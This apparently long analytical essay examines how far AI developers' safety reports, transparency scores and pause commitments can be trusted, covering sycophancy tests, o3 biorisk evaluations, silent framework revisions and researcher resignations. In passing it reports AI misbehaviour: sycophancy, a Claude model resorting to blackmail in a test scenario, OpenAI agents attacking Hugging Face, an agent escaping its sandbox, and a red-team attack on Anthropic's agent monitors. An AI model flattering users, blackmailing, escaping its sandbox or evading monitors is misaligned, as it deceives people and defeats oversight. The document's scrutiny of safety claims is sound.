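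Sycophancy remains common in newer models from several companies. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them in conversations where a simulated user kept pressing for agreement or praise. GPT-6 Astra failed 27% of the sycophancy scenarios, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 64%. These figures are not comparable with OpenAI's 6%, because *FIGS* used longer conversations and favoured scenarios that another model had already failed. In 94% of the failures, the sycophancy appeared only after the model's first reply, so a single-question test would have missed it.

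Instructing GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first cut its sycophancy failures to 3%. But in separate tests of whether it acknowledged users' feelings, failures rose from 1% to 15%. A more carefully written instruction, which also asked for warmth, cut sycophancy to 8% without making the model colder. The researchers had tuned that instruction to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. The result still suggests that developers can remove much of the flattery without retraining the model, if they are willing to risk losing some of the users who liked being flattered.

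## Do developers' safety reports support their conclusions?

Suppose the system card for the medical model reports that doctors judged 98% of its answers safe, and concludes that parents can use it without supervision. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the first claim descriptive and the second normative, because the second includes a judgement that the other 2% are not bad enough to stop the release.

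As with sponsored drug trials, a reader has to check the steps between the results and the conclusion.

### OpenAI's conclusion about o3

OpenAI's safety report for o3, a model it released in April 2025, is a clear example of a missing step. OpenAI had set a "High" danger threshold for biology, which a model would cross if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The company wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of this, but concluded that o3 had not crossed the threshold.

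OpenAI's published evidence included four tests of o3's biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. o3 did so well on the first that OpenAI described the test as close to saturation, the point at which most scores are too near the top to be informative. o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three.

Those scores look more like evidence of danger than of safety. OpenAI may have had a good reason to conclude otherwise. For example, a written test does not show whether a novice could do the laboratory work, and a novice may not know what to ask. But OpenAI did not explain its reasoning or say what result would have changed its conclusion.

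Outsiders could not rerun the tests either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored OpenAI zero on whether it had published the code and prompts needed to reproduce its risk tests for o3.

| Step | What OpenAI published | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tests | Descriptions of four tests | Whether the subjects seem relevant |
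| Getting the model's best performance | Few details | Very little |
| Scoring the answers | o3's scores, with experts' scores for comparison on three tests | Whether o3 beat the experts, if the scores are right |
| Setting the threshold | A definition in words | Whether the definition is sensible, but not which score would cross it |
| Reaching the conclusion | The verdict | Nothing, because OpenAI gave no argument for it |

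In July 2025, OpenAI decided as a precaution to treat a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as having crossed the threshold, though it had no definitive evidence. The decision suggests that no particular score marked the threshold.

Other companies' reports from that spring had similar gaps. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help with the key stages of making a weapon. It published results from six multiple-choice tests but did not compare them with human scores. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons, but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds on its individual tests meant. It also noted repeatedly that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, so a somewhat weaker model might be too. Google's hacking tests were more convincing because Gemini's scores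 were low enough to fit the conclusion that it was not a threat.

Reports have improved since then. An April 2026 version of Anthropic's safety framework commits the company to publishing risk reports with as few redactions as possible and giving outside reviewers a private version. A risk report has to argue for its conclusion, so it answers part of the criticism. Vishwarupe and colleagues studied the release of Claude Mythos Preview that month because they considered it the most cooperative disclosure available. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two British organisations published their own evaluations. But Anthropic had redacted important sections and relied heavily on its own methods, and outsiders could not reproduce the results behind its safety claims.

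### How hard the testers tried

A low score on a dangerous task is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. Real users can give a model better tools, tell it to continue when it gives up, and pick the best of several attempts. Developers' own tests have sometimes fallen well short of this:

- Meta concluded from its tests that one of its models was not dangerous at hacking. When other researchers repeated the tests with a better setup, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was right, but its evidence did not support it.
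- Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72.
- Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from an older Claude model on a set of AI research tasks. METR had already got 0.51 from the same model on the same tasks.

The chance of success can depend heavily on how many attempts a model is allowed. If a model has an independent 20% chance of success each time, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Which figure is the right one to publish depends on the claim. An attacker trying to break into a computer can tell when an attempt has worked, so the 89% is the better guide to the danger. A parent who got ten different doses from the medical model would not know which was correct, so the 20% matters more to them. Readers need to know which figure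 the developer used and why.

### The claims that are hardest to check

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most consequential safety claims are often the least reproducible. They list five kinds, each with an invented example:

| Kind of claim | Example | What developers typically withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on a standard test | The prompts and the instructions to graders |
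| Improvement from alignment training | Training cut toxic replies by 80% | The system that scored replies during training |
| Red-team result | Outside experts found no help with weapons above the threshold | The procedure and the reason for the threshold |
| Control | The model refuses 99% of attempts to trick it | The attempts and the scoring rules |
| Overall risk | The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | A clear method, and access for independent testers |

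They rate reproducibility as high for a standard image-recognition test, because anyone can get the code, the model and the test images, but as "near zero" for a developer's conclusion about risks to society as a whole.

These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, presented in a position paper. The researchers did not sample claims and count how many an outsider could reproduce. The pattern is plausible, but some of it is unavoidable. Two teams can run the same test and agree that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, then disagree about whether 94% is enough. No experiment can settle that disagreement, so the developer has to give reasons. Publishing every prompt OpenAI used on o3 would have let outsiders check the scores, but it would not have explained why expert-level scores were acceptable.

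Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, to set rules for papers that make such claims. By default, authors would publish whatever others need to repeat the test. If that would be dangerous, a few independent experts would examine the evidence in confidence. If that was also impossible, the authors could mention the result but not use it to argue that the model was safe enough to release.

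The last rule is a good one for any safety report because it penalizes secrecy. The proposal's weakness is that companies don't need a conference to publish a system card. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that AI companies still submit their most important work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it legitimacy. That may be true of research papers, but a company that wants to reassure its customers on launch day will publish on its own website.

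### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have measured disclosure more systematically. Their index scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions, with one point for each adequate disclosure. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern what happens when people use it. Two researchers score every answer independently, and the company can then respond. In 2025 the two scorers agreed 89% of the time, and companies' responses raised the average score by almost ten points.

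The average score in the 2025 edition of the index, the most recent, was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14. At least part of the drop came from changes the researchers made, so it doesn't show that companies became much more secretive within a year. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and some of the revised questions were stricter. The researchers also added four companies, all of which scored below average. Without them, the average would have been about 49.

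How companies treated the index is better evidence of a decline. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before.

The results on safety are more informative than the overall score:

| What the company disclosed about its main model | Companies, out of 13 |
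|---|---|
| Tests of the model's abilities | 12 |
| The danger thresholds it uses | 7 |
| Tests of the model's risks, published at release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well its safety measures work | 3 |
| Risk tests that outsiders can repeat | 1 (IBM) |
| How far test questions overlap with the training data | 0 |

Companies publish what helps them sell, as the economics of disclosure would predict. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability scores attract customers, while reports of risks could help people who sue the company. The three highest-ranked companies are among the four that sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues think business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the risk.

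The missing information about overlap between training and test data matters because a model can memorise answers it saw in training. The index's question about overlap concerns tests of ability, but safety tests have the same problem, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's training on test-like dilemmas illustrated.

The index measures disclosure, not safety. A company could get a high score by publishing full details of terrible results, so IBM's 95 does not show that its model is safer than Claude. A low score doesn't show that a company is hiding anything bad, but it does mean that customers have to take more on trust.

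Safety information for models that anyone can download also often lacks supporting evidence. A hospital building a medical assistant on one of these models might look for safety information in its "model card", a short document that accompanies the download. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Almost all had a card, and 75% of the models had some safety information, but it was often only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, without explaining how anyone had tested the model or when it failed. More popular models did not have more thorough documentation. The study measured thoroughness by counting safety-related words, which is a crude measure because a card can mention weapons many times without describing any tests.

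### Safety scores that rise with ability

A test called a safety test can also mostly measure something else. Richard Ren and colleagues examined this in their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*. They statistically combined many language models' scores on standard tests of ability into one general score for each model. They then calculated how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by general ability. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

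Scores on many popular safety tests, including tests of truthfulness and moral judgement, correlated strongly with models' ability. A developer could therefore report a higher safety score by building a larger model, without doing any extra work on safety. On tests of weapons knowledge, however, more capable models were more dangerous because they knew more about making weapons.

Greater ability can make a model safer. A model that knows more medicine will give fewer wrong doses, which helps patients whether or not the improvement came from safety work. But a high score on a safety test that measures this kind of ability is no evidence that the developer has addressed dangers that greater ability does not reduce.

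The models in that study are now old, and some newer tests clearly measure something other than ability. In Petrova and Burden's sales scenarios, Gemini 3 Pro failed almost twice as often as Llama 3.3, an older and much less capable model. A reader of a system card can ask whether a more capable model with no extra safety training would have got the same score.

### The developers' case

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. The questions in a test about biological weapons could guide someone trying to make such weapons, and a full description of a safety filter would help people evade it. Publishing a test can also ruin it, because the questions may end up in the training data of later models.

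Security does not explain every omission, though. Anthropic and Google have both cited security as a reason for withholding other information, but both publish enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the index's point for it. The reports on o3 and its rivals also left out the score that would have stopped a release and the number of attempts allowed, which developers could publish without helping an attacker.

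Developers can also point out that they publish far more than they used to. Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models, published in May 2025, was about 120 pages long. That length can make it harder for a hospital to judge whether one conclusion is justified, but it gives experts more to examine.

Developers sometimes publish findings that make their models look bad. The Claude 4 system card reported that the model would resort to blackmail in a fictional scenario. OpenAI's report on o3 disclosed that the model gave false answers to 33% of questions in a test about people, about twice the rate of its predecessor, o1. These findings are more credible than flattering ones because the companies had a commercial reason to leave them out. They also show that the people writing the reports had some freedom to include bad news. But a company can be candid about its model's hallucinations and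 still be too optimistic about weapons risks, so candour on one subject doesn't make every conclusion in the same report reliable.

A report is also more convincing if a bad result can stop a launch. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new Astra model after the model failed the company's own safety tests, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

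### Models used inside the company

Companies usually publish system cards when they release a model, so the cards can miss dangers that arise earlier. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and it had not disclosed in any system card that such a model existed.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes that developers report what the models they use internally can do, how staff use them, what safety measures are in place and who is in charge. For example, a developer would disclose how long its agents work without human direction, what share of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to get a model past the monitors.

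An employee of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Before this exercise, Anthropic could have truthfully written in a system card that it monitors its agents, but readers would not have known how well the monitoring worked.

Charnock and colleagues accept that disclosure could reveal research plans to competitors, help attackers, or even help a misaligned model avoid its safeguards. A report that one company is devoting much more computing power to internal work might also prompt its rivals to hurry. The researchers therefore propose publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They also suggest reporting test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

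This would fill a gap, but their definition may be too narrow. It covers models that do important work for the company, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining its core systems. It might not cover a research model that is only being tested, as the models that attacked Hugging Face were. A better rule would cover any model that can act on real systems, whatever its purpose.

### David Robinson's resignation

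David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) credits him with the safety reports for 12 launches during his three and a half years at the company. He also led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article about his departure.

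Robinson explained his decision in an essay in The Atlantic. According to Constantin, he wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" but that this no longer worked as AI became more capable, and he cited its failure to stop its models going astray during tests. He described his former colleagues as smart people who tried to make good choices, but thought the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He also told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

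OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

Robinson's criticism deserves weight because he knew how OpenAI produced its reports. He criticized the company's pace and culture, which is not evidence that any particular figure was false. But pace and culture can affect the steps that outsiders cannot check, such as how hard the testers tried and whether anyone had time to question the conclusion. OpenAI's reply describes improvements to security and testing, but these would not necessarily slow the launches he complained about.

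Some people online were more sceptical of Robinson. 爱范儿 quotes a demand that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how much stock they held and sold. That information would help readers judge his motives, although someone who has already made money from the company may find it easier to speak freely.

The day before Robinson's essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that three alignment and safety researchers had left OpenAI. The company said it parted with them because they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who was OpenAI's chief futurist until July, agreed that safety researchers should not be free to reveal any technical secret they liked. But he thought OpenAI had disclosed too little about the kind of information involved for the public to judge whether its decision was justified.

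## Do developers keep their safety promises under competition?

A safety framework states what a developer promises to do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic published one of the earliest, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version defined levels of model ability and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

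### The cost of pausing alone

Suppose two rival developers are each considering a three-month pause. One that pauses alone loses $2 billion in sales, and its rival picks up $1.5 billion of that. If both pause, customers have nowhere better to go, so each loses only $300 million. Both developers also care about the danger. Each would pay $1 billion for the extra safety of a joint pause, but only $200 million for a pause by one of them, because the other's model will come out anyway. Compared with neither pausing, a developer's result is:

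| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | +$700 million | −$1.8 billion |
| Developer continues | +$1.7 billion | 0 |

Each developer does better by continuing, whatever its rival does, so both continue, although both would prefer a joint pause. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises in this example even though both developers are sincere about safety.

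Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can also encourage responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". This is his account of his own company, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that cost little. In the example above, the recruiting benefit would have to be worth nearly $2 billion to make pausing alone profitable.

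### Measuring silent revisions

A company can also rewrite a promise before it comes due. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examines how often developers do this without telling readers. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 versions of twelve developers' public safety frameworks, along with whatever each company had published about its revisions. Seven of the developers had issued at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions line by line, which produced 710 commitments to classify.

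If the framework for the medical model said "outside doctors will test every new model before release", and the next version said "we may invite outside doctors to test new models", Zhu would match the two sentences and mark the commitment as weakened. The other possible labels are kept, strengthened, removed, moved to another document and newly added. A change is "material" if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the company will disclose or what happens as a result.

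Zhu then asked what someone would learn from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. If the account says that outside testing is now optional, the change is announced. If it says only "we updated our approach to outside testing", the change is partially announced, because the reader knows where to look but not what happened. If it doesn't mention outside testing, the change is silent. The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

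strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Developers published some account of the revision for eight of the twelve pairs. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published none. Across the eight, developers made 392 material changes. They announced 140, partially announced 134 and made 118 silently. The strict rate counts both partially announced and silent changes, so it is 252 ÷ 392, or 64%. The lenient rate counts only silent changes, so it is 118 ÷ 392, or 30%.

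Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. On the strict standard, companies left 70% of weakenings unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger threshold as substantially accelerating AI research, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. It then dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates", while describing its thresholds as "sharpened" in the announcement. OpenAI had committed to keep enabling outside research and government access, but it made this discretionary and did not mention the change in its twelve-item changelog.

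The 75% figure leaves out 173 commitments that the companies added. If these additions count as changes, weakenings make up about 48% of the total. A simple count can't show whether a new promise to publish a report makes up for a lost promise to stop. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one way and looser in another. Without those mixed cases, the share falls from 75% to 70%.

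### How far to trust the 64%

A Claude model first classified all 710 commitments. Zhu reviewed 244 of the classifications individually and accepted the rest after a spot-check of 45 led to one correction. Later re-runs by Claude exposed many more disagreements, and Zhu rechecked those cases and changed 84 from silent to partially announced. No other person classified the changes independently, so nobody would have caught a misreading of the rules that Claude and Zhu shared.

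The models agreed well on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, but much less on whether the company had announced the change, which the strict rate depends on. On a sample of 50 commitments, classifications by two other Claude models gave strict rates of 52% and 55%, while Zhu's own gave 58%. The true figure could easily be several points away from 64%, but the error would have to be much larger for companies to have announced most of their changes clearly.

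The counting method matters more. If a company describes a revision section by section, counting one commitment as three makes the company look more secretive. When Zhu grouped changes by section, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. No comparable figure exists for other industries, so nobody knows whether AI companies are unusually bad at this.

The gap between weakenings and strengthenings appeared in seven of the eight pairs. If direction made no difference and every change were independent, a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time. But changes within one revision are not independent, because the same few people probably described them all, so the 2% figure overstates the strength of the evidence. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. The people who write a changelog may just be keener to describe the new things they have built.

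Developers could easily show what they have changed in their safety policies by publishing a "redline", a copy marked up with every edit, as Anthropic does for most of its revisions. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced, the redline showed all five material changes, but the changelog and version history did not clearly identify two of them. California and the European Union require companies to explain their revisions, but not to list every changed commitment.

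### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its largest revision, and rolled back the promise to pause. It did not publish a redline showing the changes. The policy's stated reason, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), is that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, that "could result in a world that is less safe". Anthropic also said that its danger thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds public safety goals on which the company will grade itself, and includes an appendix of commitments that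 relate to competitors.

Anthropic acted within its own rules. It had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But many readers had thought the promise was firmer, and Anthropic benefited from that impression.

The argument about rivals is reasonable and matches the table above, in which a developer that pauses alone gives up a lot for little safety. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to pause only if rivals do is of little use to someone who worries that they won't.

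Zhu found 86 material changes in this revision. Of these, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, four strengthened one and 26 were new. Anthropic publicly explained its most important retreat, the loosening of commitments that bound it alone, at length. But it did not identify 27 of the changes at all. One ended a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards, and another moved the commitments on security audits into a separate document.

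### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It requires OpenAI to first confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

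Acknowledging a change publicly is better than making it silently, but such a clause can let the least careful company lower the standard for everyone. If a rival released a model with no safeguards against helping to make weapons, OpenAI could keep only weak safeguards and still be more protective than the rival. A third company with the same clause could then set its safeguards slightly above or below OpenAI's. OpenAI alone would also decide whether the conditions in its clause were met.

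### When developers held back

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had "critical" hacking abilities. It had promised in its framework to slow development in that case until it had the right safeguards, which meant slowing down while its main rival kept going. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused any development for safety reasons.

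Four days before that disclosure, Anthropic had said that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this reversed the two companies' usual roles. Both companies were preparing to go public, which would make a delay especially unwelcome.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the pause brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. These sacrifices are good evidence that a developer will sometimes act on its framework even when a rival does not do the same.

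The pause was also short and partial. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, within five weeks of announcing the danger. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that so many people were using the model by then that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A much longer delay would have cost far more, and OpenAI's conduct in August can't show whether it would have accepted one. The company also said it was rewriting the framework that had just constrained it. It had good reason to, since much of the text dated from 2023, but anyone relying on the framework will need to compare the two versions.

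Other pressures pushed in the same direction as the promise. The attack on Hugging Face was public, and several senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. He thought how long such efforts lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard companies found it to verify alignment.

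OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after an agent escaped its sandbox, and shelved a launch later that month. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying pre-training of its next model from November to January. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 employees to safety work.

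Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", but outsiders can't easily judge that because they never saw the original schedule. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the state of the art and using it in research to improve later models. Amodei had previously called for 60 days and acknowledged the difference, which may be a fair measure of what a company thinks it can do alone.

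### Scoring the promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well 16 companies had kept the eight voluntary commitments they made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, while the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

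Like the transparency index, these scores depend on what companies disclosed, so a company that kept a promise but published no evidence got the same zero as one that ignored it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades developers more broadly, using a panel of outside experts. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic came top with a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. The institute also campaigns, and in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller would probably give the same plans higher marks. The grades also measure whether the panel thinks a company is doing enough, so a developer could keep all its promises and still get a D.

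### Resignations and the call to leave

Employees can see whether a company keeps its promises long before outsiders can. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The following month, Yoshua Bengio published an essay called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

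Some who stayed share much of Coxon's fear. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger responded to the public alarm by estimating the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, although he judged current models to be low-risk. So the disagreement is partly about where a worried researcher can do the most good. Someone who leaves can speak more freely and no longer helps to build the next model, but the company will make its next decision without that person and may hire someone less concerned.

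Amodei's race to the top gives researchers a reason to stay at careful companies, since it depends on those companies attracting the best people. It also implies that departures can hurt a company. If Freedman is right that OpenAI paused partly to avoid losing more researchers, the possibility of resignations influenced the company while those researchers still worked there, though it can have that effect only if people do sometimes leave.

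In July 2026, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta also jointly asked the US government to help build a plan for slowing down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They were asking for a way out of the prisoner's dilemma, since no single employer could provide one.

### Agreements between rivals

In the earlier example, a developer that breaks a joint pause gains $1 billion, the difference between $1.7 billion and $700 million. An agreement will hold only if cheating costs more than that on average:

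chance of being caught × penalty > gain from cheating

If inspectors would catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to exceed $2 billion. With no inspectors, no penalty is large enough.

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, then agree on common standards and limits on the speed of progress, and finally seek coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators this access without waiting for other companies. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law can treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as collusion, even if its purpose is safety.

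The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed that month. Amodei said it advocated steps similar to his plan for outside evaluators across the industry. Advocating these steps without requiring them leaves the penalty in the inequality unchanged.

Dave Karpf objects to letting the industry set its own pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A leader may well prefer a speed limit that keeps everyone in their current order. A joint pause could still reduce the danger whatever Amodei's motives, but the leader's interest in one is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to set the terms.

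Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal on 30 November, hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to loosen the limits as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal leaves out details that would affect rivals' decisions. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

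### Kaplan's objections to perplexity

OpenAI did suggest a yardstick. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers base shared limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. Take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, average the negative logarithms to get the "loss", and then

perplexity = e^loss

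A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a loss of about 2.3 and a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, the loss falls to about 1.6 and the perplexity to 5. Lower numbers mean better prediction, so under a limit, developers would agree not to train a model below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor its behaviour well enough.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Altman and Brockman's essay four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures, which companies rarely share, and offered to work on common measures. He also objected to using loss as a limit, arguing that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

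Perplexity describes a model before reinforcement learning. Two developers could both stop at a perplexity of 5, and one could then do ten times as much reinforcement learning and produce a far more capable agent without breaking the agreement. Pachocki wanted to use other measurements alongside perplexity, which would help if they covered what happens after pre-training. Without measurements that do, a perplexity limit would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which can teach models to cheat.

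## Do companies overstate danger to sell their products?

Suppose the developer of the medical model announces that its next version understands drugs well enough to help a poisoner avoid detection, so the company will sell it only to approved hospitals. A hospital manager will take this as a warning, but also as a claim that the model knows more pharmacology than anything else on the market.

Critics argue that many warnings about AI benefit the companies that issue them. They say that calling a technology dangerous also advertises its power, which attracts investors, and that frightened governments write rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Warnings could have these effects even if every one were accurate. A company overstates a danger only if it describes the danger as more likely or worse than its evidence supports.

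### The critics' case

The columnist Parmy Olson calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (2026). Serazio, a professor of communication, makes a milder argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He accepts that the risks may be real, but thinks a warning can also serve as an advertisement, whether or not the speaker intends it. Investors who have put in hundreds of billions of dollars need to believe the technology is extraordinarily powerful, and a warning that it could end civilisation suggests that it can also handle ordinary tasks such as answering emails.

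Serazio also studied more than 70 television commercials for AI, and these count against his argument. They focused on efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs, so companies evidently don't think warnings about extinction help sell chatbots to the public. His argument is more plausible for investors, but it is hard to test because the models that prompt the strongest warnings are usually also the most capable, and investors would want to invest in those even without the warnings.

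In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport criticizes an Anthropic report about AI that improves itself beyond human control, and calls such warnings "doom trolling". He compares the report to Ford publishing a slick warning that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport argues that AI companies that believe their warnings must stop work at once and try to stop everyone else, and that those that don't are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

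This leaves out a third position, that one company stopping alone would achieve little, as in the prisoner's dilemma over pausing. Ford could end the danger from its trucks by withdrawing them, but Anthropic could not end the danger it describes by withdrawing Claude if its rivals were building similar systems. This position is convenient for anyone who wants to keep building, but people can hold it honestly.

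Uljan Sharka, chief executive of the European AI company Domyn, says in *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety* (VandeHei, 2026) that the technology has plateaued, that the companies train their models to behave in frightening ways, and that the talk of doom props up their valuations before they sell shares. VandeHei points out that Sharka also has a commercial motive, because he sells a competing product.

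Sharka was wrong about the plateau. Within a month, Anthropic had announced Claude's machine-checked proofs for 123 software libraries. His argument about training is stronger, since OpenAI itself found that training had reinforced some of the behaviour behind its agents' attack on Hugging Face. But Hugging Face, not OpenAI, discovered and announced the attack, so it seems unlikely that OpenAI staged it to scare people.

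OpenAI and Anthropic reply that their fears come from private tests on models Sharka has never seen. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) notes that the companies work with new models weeks before the public does. This early access makes their warnings better informed but harder for anyone else to check.

The complaint about safety rules is that they can burden small companies more than large ones. A rule that costs every developer $20 million a year would take 0.04% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in sales, and 40% of the revenue of a start-up with $50 million. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small firms. Companies may also want rules for other reasons, such as replacing stricter ones. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic that was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. It would have overridden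 so much state law that he was not sure it was better than no bill. Such motives are a reason to read a company's proposals closely, but they are not evidence about whether the danger is real.

### GPT-2 and the GPT-4 story

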